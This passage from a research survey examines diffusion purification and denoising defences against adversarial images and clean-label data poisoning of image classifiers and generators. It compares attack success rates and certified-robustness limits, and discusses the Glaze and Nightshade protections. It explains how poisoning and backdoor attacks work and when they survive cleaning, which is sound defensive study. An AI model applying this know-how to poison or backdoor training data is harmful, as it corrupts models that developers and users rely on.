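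Many attacks use less than the full allowance. Liu and Wei made their perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that improves a perturbation in small steps. Their perturbations were about 60% of the maximum ℓ2 size, which still leaves a signal of about six standard deviations.

Reducing a full-size perturbation to one standard deviation would take a t* of about 0.5. The picture would then have a weight of 0.28 and the noise 0.96, so little of a small photograph would survive. At the levels defenders use, noise makes the perturbation hard to see but does not erase it, so the cleaning must depend largely on the denoiser. The denoiser was trained on ordinary photographs and tends to remove unfamiliar faint patterns along with the noise.

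### How much noise is enough?

Too little noise leaves the perturbation effective, while too much destroys the content. Nie and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed against purifiers. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%. Over a wider range of t*, clean accuracy fell steadily, whereas robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the type of attack.

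The right noise level also depends on the pictures and on which details matter. For CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, Nie and colleagues used a t* of 0.4 or 0.5 against perturbations of up to 16/255. Raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced the clean accuracy of a glasses classifier only from 93.9% to 93.8%, but reduced that of a smile classifier from 89.8% to 87.6%, presumably because it takes less noise to hide a slight change in the mouth than a pair of glasses.

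Purification can damage an image in ways that classification accuracy doesn't measure but that would matter to a content service. Chen and Lu purified clean ImageNet pictures and compared them with the originals using structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 for identical images. Images purified with DiffPure averaged 0.73, and in one picture the textures of a kiwi, some bread and a strawberry visibly changed. A classifier may still recognise the strawberry, but a photographer who uploaded the picture for a small edit would probably object to the other changes.

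Nguyen and colleagues try to ease the trade-off by adding more noise and then correcting the result. Their method, NADD, steers the image towards a ring-shaped region around the original. The outer edge limits how far the content can drift, while the inner edge keeps the result from staying so close to the original that the attack still works.

### Purification moves images away from the original

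Purification usually makes an attacked image a worse copy of its clean original, rather than undoing the perturbation. Liu and Wei measured the distance between each image and its clean original before and after purification. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and structural similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The distance also increased on ImageNet, with several attacks, and with random noise in place of an attack.

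They also tested the explanation suggested by Nie and colleagues' theorem, that purification works by bringing the two distributions together. Purified images as a group moved closer to clean images on a standard measure of distribution distance. However, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy across purifiers and noise levels.

Liu and Wei propose two other sources of robustness, compression and randomness. To separate the two, they fixed the random noise so that the purifier treated every input the same way. They then purified many slightly perturbed versions of one image and measured how widely the outputs spread around their average. The radius of this spread shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. Purification moved all the versions to a new place but also pushed them closer together, so a classifier was less likely to give them different labels. When the noise varied,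 the radius grew to 3.28.

The amount of compression predicts how much protection remains when the attacker knows the exact noise:

| Timestep t*, out of 1,000 | Size of a small change after purification | Robust accuracy with known noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

Each image has a threshold, the size of the smallest perturbation that would fool the classifier. If purification shrinks an attack to 23% of its size, only images with thresholds above that reduced size survive. Many thresholds fall in a narrow range, so shrinking the attack a little more can save many images, which explains the jump in the lower rows. From these thresholds alone, Liu and Wei predicted a robust accuracy of 26.0% at timestep 100, close to the measured 23.7%.

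Most of the compression comes from removing noise rather than adding it. By one calculation, the noising formula shrinks differences by only about a tenth. A variant that ran only the reverse process, without adding noise first, compressed changes more than the full procedure did. It reduced them to 20% of their size at timestep 100, and it reached 34.9% robust accuracy. This fits the worked example, in which the added noise left the perturbation in place.

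To explain why denoising compresses some changes and not others, Liu and Wei start with a simple case in which the data follow a bell curve in every direction. One step of size h along the score multiplies a deviation from the centre by 1 − h/v, where v is the variance of the data in that direction. With h at 0.1, a deviation shrinks to 90% of its size where v is 1, but to 50% where v is 0.2. After five steps, 59% of the first deviation remains, but only 3% of the second.

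Natural images vary a lot in a few directions, such as lighting or the position of an object, and very little in most others. Faint speckle lies mainly in the directions where real photographs hardly vary, so a denoiser suppresses it. The denoiser mostly preserves a change that turns one plausible photograph into another. Purification should therefore be much less useful against a poisoned picture that looks like an ordinary photograph in every detail.

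The rest of the protection comes from randomness that the attacker can't predict. Robust accuracy at timestep 100 against a basic PGD attack was 71.9% when the attacker could not predict the noise and 23.7% when the attacker knew it. Perturbations that Liu and Wei made for one set of random numbers had an average correlation of only 0.08 with those for another. In an earlier experiment by Nie and colleagues, replacing the random reverse process with a deterministic one also cut robust accuracy, from 70.6% to 39.9%, with little change in clean accuracy. Attackers don't normally know a service's random numbers, so this protection has some practical value, but it may shrink as attackers get better at finding perturbations that work for many sets of numbers.

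Evidence from individual pixels also suggests that purifiers seldom restore the original. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added five random patterns to an image, each changing every pixel by 16/255, and averaged ten purification runs for each version. They classed a pixel as purified if its output hardly changed, and as smoothed if its output always moved in the same direction, whether the added change was positive or negative. They classed all other pixels as sensitive, meaning that an attacker could still exploit them.

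Smoothed pixels were more common than purified ones across filters, JPEG compression and diffusion purifiers. This was judged from the resulting maps, not counted, and the tests used random patterns instead of real attacks. Even so, both this study and Liu and Wei's found that purification weakens a perturbation's effect without restoring the original image.

### Using purification as a detector

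A defender can also keep the original image and use purification only as a test. The system classifies the image, purifies a copy, classifies the copy and raises an alarm if the labels differ. If a perturbation has made the classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, purification should restore the label "panda". The same test could work with captions, for example when a captioner describes a picture as a cat before purification and as a statue afterwards. If an image passes the test, the service can use the original, which has lost no detail.

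A false alarm occurs when purification changes the label of a clean image. A miss occurs when an attacked image gets the same label before and after purification, usually because the perturbation remains. More noise tends to reduce misses but causes more false alarms.

Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures allow an estimate of a detector's false alarms and misses, although they did not test one. They used 500 photographs that a standard classifier labelled correctly, and a PGD attack, with a limit of 4/255, that targeted only the classifier and fooled it every time. Any clean photograph labelled wrongly after purification would be a false alarm. The number of attacked photographs still labelled wrongly is an upper limit on misses, since some may have received a different wrong label, which would still trigger the alarm.

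| Purifier | False alarms | Misses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0% | 31.4% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% |
| MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the suspect image as a guide | 7.6% | 24.8% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| SSNI, which adjusts the noise to each image | 2.2% | 6.2% |

DiffPure would be a much better detector of ordinary attacks than JPEG compression, but its 4.8% false-alarm rate is still high for a large service. If ten out of 10,000 uploaded images were attacks, the detector would catch at least nine and raise about 480 false alarms. The false-alarm rate could be higher in practice, because the test left out photographs that the classifier found difficult, and purification can easily change how the classifier labels those. An attacker who optimises the perturbation to survive purification can also make the detector miss many more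 attacks.

Comparing the images themselves requires no classifier, but the purifier's randomness obscures the comparison. Liu and Wei found that this randomness caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as small changes to the input did. Their distances also suggest that the signal of an attack would be weak. If purification moves a clean CIFAR-10 image by about 3.6, and the attack adds a perturbation of size 1.08 in an unrelated direction, the attacked image moves by √(3.6² + 1.08²), or about 3.8. That increase of about 4% would be hard to distinguish from the normal differences between pictures. Averaging several runs would reduce the randomness but take several times as much computation.

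Both tests also depend on measuring what the perturbation changes. A Nightshade picture of a dog should get the label "dog" before and after purification, because its perturbation targets the generator's encoder. A defender would probably have to compare the encoder's output for the two versions to detect the poisoning.

### Speed

Purification is slow because each reverse step requires a full pass through a large network. Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on an Nvidia V100, a graphics card from 2017. A CIFAR-10 image took 10.6 seconds with a t* of 0.1, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. An ImageNet picture took 17.1 seconds with a t* of 0.15, 276 times as long as classification. Stronger purification takes longer because the time increases in proportion to t*.

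Newer hardware and methods have made purification faster. On an H100, a more recent card, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture for DiffPure and 1.08 seconds for NADD, which uses a different type of diffusion model and needs only 29 steps. At those speeds, one card would take about 48 days to process a million pictures with DiffPure and 12.5 days with NADD.

### When the purifier has learned from different pictures

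A diffusion model pulls images towards those it trained on, so its training data should match the pictures it has to clean. Chen and Lu tested this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two closely related collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.45% with matching training data and 69.0% with mismatched data.

The paper is inconsistent about which dataset the mismatched purifier was trained on. The text describes a purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to CIFAR-100, but the results table lists the reverse. The table is almost certainly right, because clean accuracy in the mismatched test was 94.5%, and the CIFAR-100 classifier reaches only 81.7% even without a purifier. A separate test on CIFAR-100 images showed a similar drop, from 61.2% with a matching purifier to 40.0% with one trained on CIFAR-10.

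All these figures come from tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which targeted only the classifier and limited perturbations to 8/255. The perturbations were not designed to survive purification, so even the 89.45% result is little evidence of how well a purifier would work against an attacker who prepared for it.

With the mismatched purifiers, clean accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.0% to 81.0% on CIFAR-100, almost the level without any purifier. This is unexpected, because a mismatched purifier should damage clean images more. Too little noise would produce this combination of better clean accuracy and worse robust accuracy. The mismatched purifiers may have changed the images less for some other reason, such as different settings, so the training data may not explain the whole drop in robust accuracy.

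Unusual colours cause a related problem, which Nie and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper. Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet pictures to match 20 other photographs. The diffusion purifiers they tested lost about twice as much accuracy as their own purifier, MAEP, which does not use diffusion. They attribute this to training. Developers often train classifiers on pictures with altered colours to make them more adaptable, but avoid this with diffusion models because it would teach them to generate unnatural images. A diffusion purifier can therefore "correct" unusual colours that the classifier would have handled well.

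MAEP learns from pairs of attacked and clean images and seems to transfer better to new datasets. After training only on CIFAR-10, it achieved 77.8% clean and 70.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.0% and 67.1% for DiffPure with a model trained on ImageNet. The attacks in this comparison also targeted only the classifier, with a limit of 4/255. A service that receives drawings, logos and screenshots as well as photographs would struggle to avoid a mismatch between those images and the purifier's training data.

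## Does diffusion denoising make a poisoned training set safe to learn from?

Purifying images when a model is used doesn't help if the model has already learned from poisoned ones, so a developer with a suspect training set would have to purify the set itself. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, tested this on image classifiers and worked out how much protection a defender can prove. The first version of the paper, *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, gave a guarantee meant to cover several ways of measuring a perturbation, but a June 2025 revision limits it to the ℓ2 norm. Both versions report that denoising cuts the success of seven attacks to between 0% and 16%, though the detailed figures in the first version vary much more than that range suggests.

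### One pass over the training set

The defender doesn't need to know whether the data contains poison, or which attack produced it:

1. Choose a noise level σ and find the matching timestep t*.
2. Add that much noise to every training picture.
3. Run a ready-made diffusion model once on each noisy picture to estimate the clean one.
4. Train the classifier in the usual way on the results, with the original labels.

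DiffPure removes the noise it adds in about 100 small steps, whereas this procedure uses a single step. This takes far less compute but produces blurrier images. A network trained to reduce squared error tends to predict the average of all the images that could have produced the noisy one, and that average has less detail than any one of them.

Most of the attacks aim to make the trained model misclassify one particular picture. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a certain photograph of a lorry as a frog. Two clean-label attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, do this by perturbing real frog pictures, which keep their correct label. Bullseye Polytope perturbs them until their features in a known pre-trained model surround those of the lorry. When the victim fine-tunes that model, it learns to label everything in that region a frog, including the lorry. Witches' Brew also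 works on models trained from scratch. Each training picture pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the attack perturbs the frog pictures so that their combined push resembles the push the lorry would give if it were labelled "frog".

Hong and colleagues ran four such attacks and three clean-label backdoors, 100 times each per setting. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could perturb 500 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 1%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, the attacker could perturb 250, or 0.25%. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 or an ℓ2 limit between about 3.5 and 6.5. In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the victim's model but had not prepared for denoising.

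Two of the backdoors succeeded in only 1% to 7% of runs on CIFAR-10 even without a defence, so their results provide almost no evidence about denoising. The table shows white-box results on CIFAR-10 for three of the more effective attacks. Each cell contains the attack success rate, with the model's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attack and limit | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
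| Bullseye Polytope, ℓ∞ | 100% (93.5%) | 0% (93.3%) | 0% (92.7%) | 1% (90.8%) |
| Witches' Brew, ℓ∞ | 65% (92.3%) | 9% (86.5%) | 3% (71.9%) | 9% (46.0%) |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor, ℓ∞ | 35% (92.4%) | 17% (86.1%) | 8% (73.0%) | 9.5% (47.0%) |
| Witches' Brew, ℓ2 | 71% (92.2%) | 54% (86.4%) | 10% (72.3%) | 11% (46.7%) |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor, ℓ2 | 40.5% (92.4%) | 66.5% (84.4%) | 19.5% (71.8%) | 13% (46.8%) |

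The result for Bullseye Polytope is about as good as a defence can get, which is surprising because the noise is so weak. DiffPure adds more than three times as much noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. On the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, a change of 16/255 is about 0.125, more than the typical noise at σ = 0.1, so the noise can't be masking the perturbation. Either the denoiser removes it, in line with Liu and Wei's findings, or the attack depends on such precise features that a slight disturbance breaks it.

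Accuracy holds up in this case because the victim only fine-tunes a model that already has good features. A model trained from scratch learns only from denoised images, which are blurrier than the ordinary images it then has to classify. Denoising at σ = 0.1 stopped most Witches' Brew attacks but raised such a model's error rate from 7.7% to 13.5%. At σ = 0.25, the error rate was 28.1%.

A less accurate model also puts more pictures in the attacker's class by accident. If its mistakes fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, an error rate of 28.1% would do this to a given picture about 3% of the time. Witches' Brew under the ℓ∞ limit succeeds at about that rate with σ = 0.25, so the attack has probably stopped working. At σ = 0.1, accidents would produce a rate of only 1.5%, so some of the measured 9% must be real successes. The success rate rises again at σ = 0.5, probably more because the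 classifier is poor than because the attack works again. Hong and colleagues explain similar rises elsewhere in the same way.

That explanation doesn't fit the last row. Denoising at σ = 0.1 increased Sleeper Agent's success from 40.5% to 66.5%, while the model still classified 84% of clean pictures correctly. A rise of 26 points over 100 runs is too large to be chance. Perhaps the blurring removed ordinary detail faster than it removed the poison, so the model relied on the poison more. An ℓ2 limit also allows large changes to a few pixels, and faint noise doesn't hide them. A defender who chose σ = 0.1 to preserve accuracy would have made this attack more effective.

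Tiny ImageNet has a similar exception. Denoising at σ = 0.1 cut the success rate of an older attack, Poison Frogs, from 79% to 3%, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time. At σ = 0.25, Hong and colleagues report a success rate of 10% to 15% for Bullseye Polytope. The best noise level therefore depends on both the dataset and the attack, and the defender knows only the dataset.

### What the accuracy buys

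Starting from a model trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, recovered some of the lost accuracy under Witches' Brew. At σ = 0.25, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 79.0%, and the attack never succeeded. The same starting model made no difference with Sleeper Agent. With Bullseye Polytope, accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 92.7% for the original pre-trained model.

Other defences achieve comparable results. FrieNDs (2022) adds as much noise to each training picture as it can without changing a model's prediction. With FrieNDs, 8% of Witches' Brew attacks succeeded and accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 9% and 86.5% for denoising at σ = 0.1. FrieNDs also did slightly better against Sleeper Agent. These differences are small for 100 runs, but they don't support the claim in the abstract that denoising reduces attack success the most and keeps the most accuracy. Denoising was clearly better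 against Bullseye Polytope, where 10% of attacks still succeeded with FrieNDs and accuracy fell by three points.

A fairer advantage of denoising is that it happens before training and doesn't change the training procedure. Adversarial training, which perturbs images throughout training to make the model more robust, reduced accuracy to 66.5% in the Witches' Brew test and left Bullseye Polytope at 96%.

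### How a vote among models becomes a proof

All of the results above come from attacks that somebody thought of. A certificate is supposed to cover the rest. The method is randomised smoothing, which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, had combined with diffusion denoising to protect test images. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against any ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 to the picture being classified. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, described the corresponding idea for training data: train many classifiers on randomly flipped labels, and the larger the winning margin in their vote, the more tampering with labels the prediction can withstand. Hong and colleagues put the randomness in the training pictures instead:

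1. Add fresh noise to the whole training set, denoise it and train a model.
2. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
3. Have every model classify the same test picture, and take the most common label as the prediction.
4. From the vote count, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that another model trained this way would give that label.
5. If p is above one half, certify the prediction up to a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

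Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to z. Since 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

To see where the radius comes from, think of the training set as one point in a space with a coordinate for every pixel value. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million coordinates. Adding noise turns the point into a cloud. An attacker who perturbs the pictures moves the point by some distance r, and the cloud moves with it, but the two clouds still overlap. If a label has probability p under the first cloud, its probability under the second is at least

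Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

whatever the denoiser and the training do to the pictures afterwards. This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), and until then the label keeps its majority.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. Changing every value in a single CIFAR-10 picture by 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 is enough to reach this radius. If the perturbation is spread evenly over 500 pictures, each value can change by only about 0.07 of a level, but an ordinary image file can't store a change smaller than one level.

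The attacks in the experiments were far larger. Changing every value of one picture by 16/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 size of 3.48. Doing this to 500 pictures gives a joint ℓ2 size of √500 × 3.48, or about 78, which is more than 240 times the certified radius. Hong and colleagues instead define the distance between two training sets as the sum of the sizes of the changes to individual pictures, which gives 500 × 3.48, or 1,740. The argument with the clouds works for the joint distance, which is never larger than the sum, so 78 is the fairer figure to compare with the radius.

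The scale of σ is also uncertain. The attack sizes are based on pixel values from 0 to 1, but the diffusion model and its noise formula use −1 to 1. If σ is on the wider scale, the attack's joint size doubles to about 156 and the gap becomes nearly 490-fold.

More votes would not close the gap. Even if 10,000 models all gave the same label, p would be about 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius would be only 0.8. The radius grows in proportion to σ, but the accuracy of the models in the certification experiment already ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot. The basic difficulty is that a similar radius covered a single picture in Carlini and colleagues' work, whereas here it has to cover the whole training set.

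### What the certificate leaves out

A developer who denoises the data once and trains one model has no certificate, because the guarantee applies only to the vote of many models. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small CIFAR-10 models at 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on one graphics card. The same procedure is infeasible for a model that takes weeks to train.

The proof also shows only that the prediction would have been the same without the tampering, not that it is correct. It doesn't cover backdoors, because the attacker changes the test picture too, and it assumes correct labels and small changes to existing pictures. Some attackers synthesise poisoned pictures instead of altering existing ones, using methods like the one described in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*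 (Sosnin et al., 2025) presents a different method that also covers altered labels and backdoors. It calculates bounds on all the weights a model could reach from tampered data, then finds the worst behaviour within those bounds.

To recover accuracy, Hong and colleagues suggest training for a few rounds on the raw, possibly poisoned set before continuing on the denoised one. This appears to break their guarantee, although they argue that it holds regardless of how training starts. The proof requires poisoned pictures to influence the model only through the noisy copies, and here they also influence it directly. Starting from a model trained on separate data does not have this problem. With Witches' Brew, training on the raw set first gained about a point of accuracy at moderate noise levels and lost almost three at σ = 1.0, so a defender loses little by avoiding it.

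Content services often keep learning after release, for instance from user ratings. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, from the software company ServiceNow, notes that much certification research assumes an attacker who changes the data once, before training begins. Such a guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can watch the model and adjust later contributions. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues worry about what users will infer from the word "guaranteed". For example, a defence with a certified radius of 0.32 could truthfully be called "certified against poisoning" even though its proof covers none of the known attacks.

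### Why do attacks fail so far beyond the proof?

Hong and colleagues note that when a defender denoises test images, the best practical attacks come within a few percentage points of the certified worst case, whereas attacks that poison training data fail even at sizes where the method can't certify anything. They suggest that either current attacks use only a fraction of the power available to them, or the certificate is loose and better mathematics could tighten it.

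Both are probably true. The certificate has to be somewhat loose, because it treats the denoiser and the training as a black box and assumes the worst possible response to every shift in the data. Its formula doesn't account for the fact that real training averages over thousands of pictures, or that a real denoiser weakens faint patterns.

The evidence that denoising works is better for weak attacks, however. Most of these attacks compute a perturbation on the assumption that the victim will use the pictures unchanged. Denoising violates that assumption, and the study didn't test attacks adapted to it. The attack that became more effective after denoising at σ = 0.1 shows that poison can survive the process even when it wasn't designed to. Hong and colleagues conclude that researchers have studied clean-label poisoning "in adversary-friendly settings" and ask for stronger attacks, with their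 defence as the baseline. Their experiments are good evidence that denoising stops the attacks of 2018 to 2022, and the certificate adds almost nothing to that evidence.

### Where does a clean purifier come from?

A diffusion model used to denoise a training set needs training data too. The ready-made models for CIFAR-10 have usually been trained on the clean originals of the pictures that the attacker perturbs in the experiment. A developer who has crawled millions of pictures from the web has no clean originals to train one on. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, raised this objection to generative purifiers in general. Instead of using a generative model, they adjust suspect pictures until their features are distributed similarly to those of a small, mostly clean reference set.

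Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *PureGen* that their purifiers remained effective when the pictures used to train them contained poison or came from a clearly different source. If only 1% of the pictures carry a faint pattern, the model still mostly learns what ordinary pictures look like. One of their two purifiers is a diffusion model trained on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels, which makes it worse at generating pictures from scratch but better at repairing slightly damaged ones. It takes 75 steps per picture.

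The other version is an energy-based model, a network G that gives low values to natural-looking pictures and high values to unnatural ones. Purification repeats the update

x ← x − h·∇G(x) + √(2h)·ε

about 150 times, where h is a small step size and ε is fresh noise. Each update moves the picture towards lower energy and shakes it slightly. Poisoned pictures tend to start with higher energy, so a defender can also choose to purify only the highest-scoring ones and leave the rest untouched. Bhat and colleagues found that the purified pictures came closest to their clean originals after about 150 steps and then drifted away. This contrasts with Liu and Wei's measurements, in which diffusion purifiers moved attacked images further from the originals, and it may reflect the gentler process. The diffusion version did move pictures further as the number of steps grew.

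Some of the same researchers then looked for a faster method. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the diffusion model with a network that compresses each picture into an 8 by 8 grid of codes, each chosen from a list of 512, and rebuilds the picture from them. The list has no codes for a poison's faint pattern, so most of the pattern disappears. A second network, trained to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones, keeps the results sharp. Like PureGen, the purifier trains on the poisoned set.

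They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. The attacks were Bullseye Polytope, gradient matching (also called Witches' Brew) and Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor. The cells again show attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% (94.8%) | 44% (94.9%) | 46% (89.8%) |
| JPEG compression | 0% (90.0%) | 1.8% (92.9%) | 0% (90.4%) |
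| PureGen, diffusion | 0% (90.9%) | 1.6% (91.0%) | 0% (91.5%) |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% (93.0%) | 1.4% (92.9%) | 0% (87.5%) |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% (92.8%) | 1.64% (94.6%) | 0% (91.4%) |

Ordinary JPEG compression stopped these attacks about as well as any of the learned purifiers, so the table can't show which of them is more secure. It mainly compares how much each one reduces accuracy, and PureVQ-GAN's accuracy is one to four points higher than the diffusion version's in two of the three tests. JPEG also stopped Wu and colleagues' mislabelling attack until the attacker took compression into account. The results here don't rule out a similar reversal for either purifier.

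Branch and colleagues describe PureVQ-GAN as more than 50 times faster than multi-step purifiers. That is plausible, since it needs one pass through a network instead of 75 or 150, but they give no table of timings. The single-step denoising by Hong and colleagues also needs only one pass, so PureVQ-GAN may have little speed advantage over it. PureVQ-GAN also purifies every test picture, which adds computation for as long as the classifier is in use.

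Branch and colleagues also describe the reconstructions as nearly lossless, which is hard to reconcile with the design. Sixty-four codes from a list of 512 amount to 72 bytes, about a fortieth of the raw picture. Either the main model keeps more information than the description implies, and so could also let more of a perturbation through, or the claim is overstated.

### When every picture is poisoned

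PureGen and PureVQ-GAN rely on most of the data being clean. *ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses attacks that perturb the entire training set so that any model trained on it performs badly on real pictures. The perturbations act as shortcuts, so the model learns to recognise each class's hidden pattern instead of the objects. On CIFAR-10, such poison can reduce accuracy from 95% to below 20%.

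A purifier trained on the poisoned data would learn the patterns too, so the defender needs some clean pictures. ECLIPSE assumes a private set of them equal to 4% of the training set, or 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. The defender adds four more copies of each, trains a small diffusion model on them and uses it to purify the poisoned set. The defender then turns 40% of the pictures grey and adds a little noise to all of them. The ECLIPSE team showed why these parts matter by removing them in turn and measuring accuracy on clean test pictures.

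| Poison | No defence | Diffusion alone | All of ECLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM (broad, smooth pattern) | 17.6% | 27.5% | 82.8% |
| LSP (broad, smooth pattern) | 24.5% | 39.9% | 84.6% |
| SEP (fine but robust pattern) | 9.0% | 45.0% | 82.9% |
| TAP (fine pattern) | 26.2% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| AR (fine pattern) | 10.6% | 84.0% | 87.3% |

Diffusion denoising removes fine speckle but leaves much of the smooth poison in place. This fits Liu and Wei's account, which implies that a denoiser would do little to correct a faint tint. Converting the images to greyscale removes the colour that carries such poison.

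In the ablation, the results for diffusion alone are identical, for all eight poisons, to those listed for AVATAR, an earlier defence that Wang and colleagues criticise for needing a full clean training set. It is therefore unclear whether the weak results come from the scarcity of clean data or from diffusion itself. Doubling ECLIPSE's clean data from 4% to 8% lowered its average accuracy from 83.8% to 80.8%, with most of the loss on SEP. This may be because a better diffusion model reproduces the poison more faithfully, though the other settings may also have suited the 4% case.

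On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 set, using ECLIPSE as a precaution reduces accuracy from 94.95% to 90.43%. JPEG compression reduces it to 85.2%, about twice the loss. Against poisoned data, ECLIPSE averaged 83.7% accuracy and JPEG 79.5%. On ImageNet pictures, with the same classifier architecture, ECLIPSE's lead shrank to 0.2 percentage points (62.1% to 61.9%).

Wang and colleagues also tested ECLIPSE against an attack designed with knowledge of it, a step missing from the main experiments by Hong and colleagues. The attack cut undefended accuracy to 25.9%, but ECLIPSE restored it to 82.6%. The test is weaker than these results suggest, because the attacker never ran the purification while optimising the poison and so could not search for patterns that survive it. Instead, the attacker turned the diffusion model's network architecture into a classifier and optimised the poison against that, together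 with the greying and the added noise. Adversarial training did just as well, at 82.8%, although the attack was not designed to beat it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ECLIPSE works less well against poison that blurs or filters pictures instead of adding a small perturbation.

None of these methods corrects a wrong label. Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2024) try to do so in *DataElixir* by tracking how a picture's predicted label changes during purification. If a picture of a cat has a trigger patch and the label "dog", its predicted label may change to "cat" once the patch fades. They flag such pictures, choose a purified version of each and assign new labels with a separately trained model. They report that this mitigated nine backdoor attacks with little loss of accuracy.

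### From classifiers to generators

The order of operations is easy to carry over to training, because a developer of an image generator can denoise a set of crawled pictures once, offline, and then train on it with existing software. Single-step denoising also keeps the computing time manageable. At about 0.04 seconds per step, the speed of Nguyen and colleagues' purifier, 400 million pictures would take about 170 days on one graphics card, or under two days on 100 cards. With 75 or 100 steps per picture, the computing time becomes a serious obstacle.

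The accuracy figures transfer poorly to image generators, because a generator learns to reproduce its training pictures, including any blur or altered texture left by denoising. A loss of 0.2 points in classification accuracy, as with Bullseye Polytope, could therefore accompany visibly worse pictures for customers. Apart from the ImageNet tests, the experiments also used pictures of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than those commercial generators work with.

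A certificate could still apply in principle, because randomised smoothing works for any question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a detector finds a dog in the output for a given prompt and starting noise. But the defender would have to train thousands of generators to vote on the answer, and the certified radius would have to cover hundreds of millions of pictures.

Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, which attack classifiers, depend on a delicate alignment with one test picture, which may be why slight noise defeats them. Someone who poisons a generator usually wants to shift a whole concept, and many roughly similar pictures can do that even if none is precisely crafted. Perturbations like Nightshade's also target the generator's encoder, so a denoised picture that a classifier labels correctly could still produce the wrong features in the encoder.

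## Can poisoned images be cleaned before an image generator trains on them?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from images that their owners altered to stop generators from learning or editing them. The faint change they add, called a protective perturbation, works in much the same way as the perturbation in a clean-label attack. Researchers can make as many protected images as they like with public tools, so these images are a convenient substitute for hostile poison.

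The best-known tools for perturbing images are Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago. Their combined downloads exceed 8.8 million, according to the website of LightShed, a method for removing these perturbations. Glaze is meant to prevent the copying of an artist's style. It repaints a copy of the picture in a moderately different style, then perturbs the original until its features resemble those of the repainted copy. A generator that trains on the result should learn the wrong style. Nightshade corrupts what a generator learns about a whole concept, and artists also use it to deter crawlers.

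Other tools from research groups include AdvDM and Mist, which search for a perturbation that makes a diffusion model's noise predictions as wrong as possible. Anti-DreamBooth does something similar for photographs of people. It is named after DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that teaches a generator to depict one person or object from a handful of pictures.

### Poison or protection?

Researchers disagree about whether adding perturbations to images or removing them is the attack. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, call the person who removes a perturbation the attacker. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, call the perturbations poisons and their removal a defence. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) calls Nightshade malicious but Glaze and Mist defensive,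 and presents an encoder that should resist all three.

Artists have a strong case for using these tools. Developers have trained on their work without asking, and an opt-out request only helps if the developer honours it. Copyright law protects particular works but not a style, so an artist whose style is copied may have no legal remedy. Adding a perturbation is one of the few measures an artist can take alone, and a developer who removes it is overriding the artist's refusal to have the work used for training.

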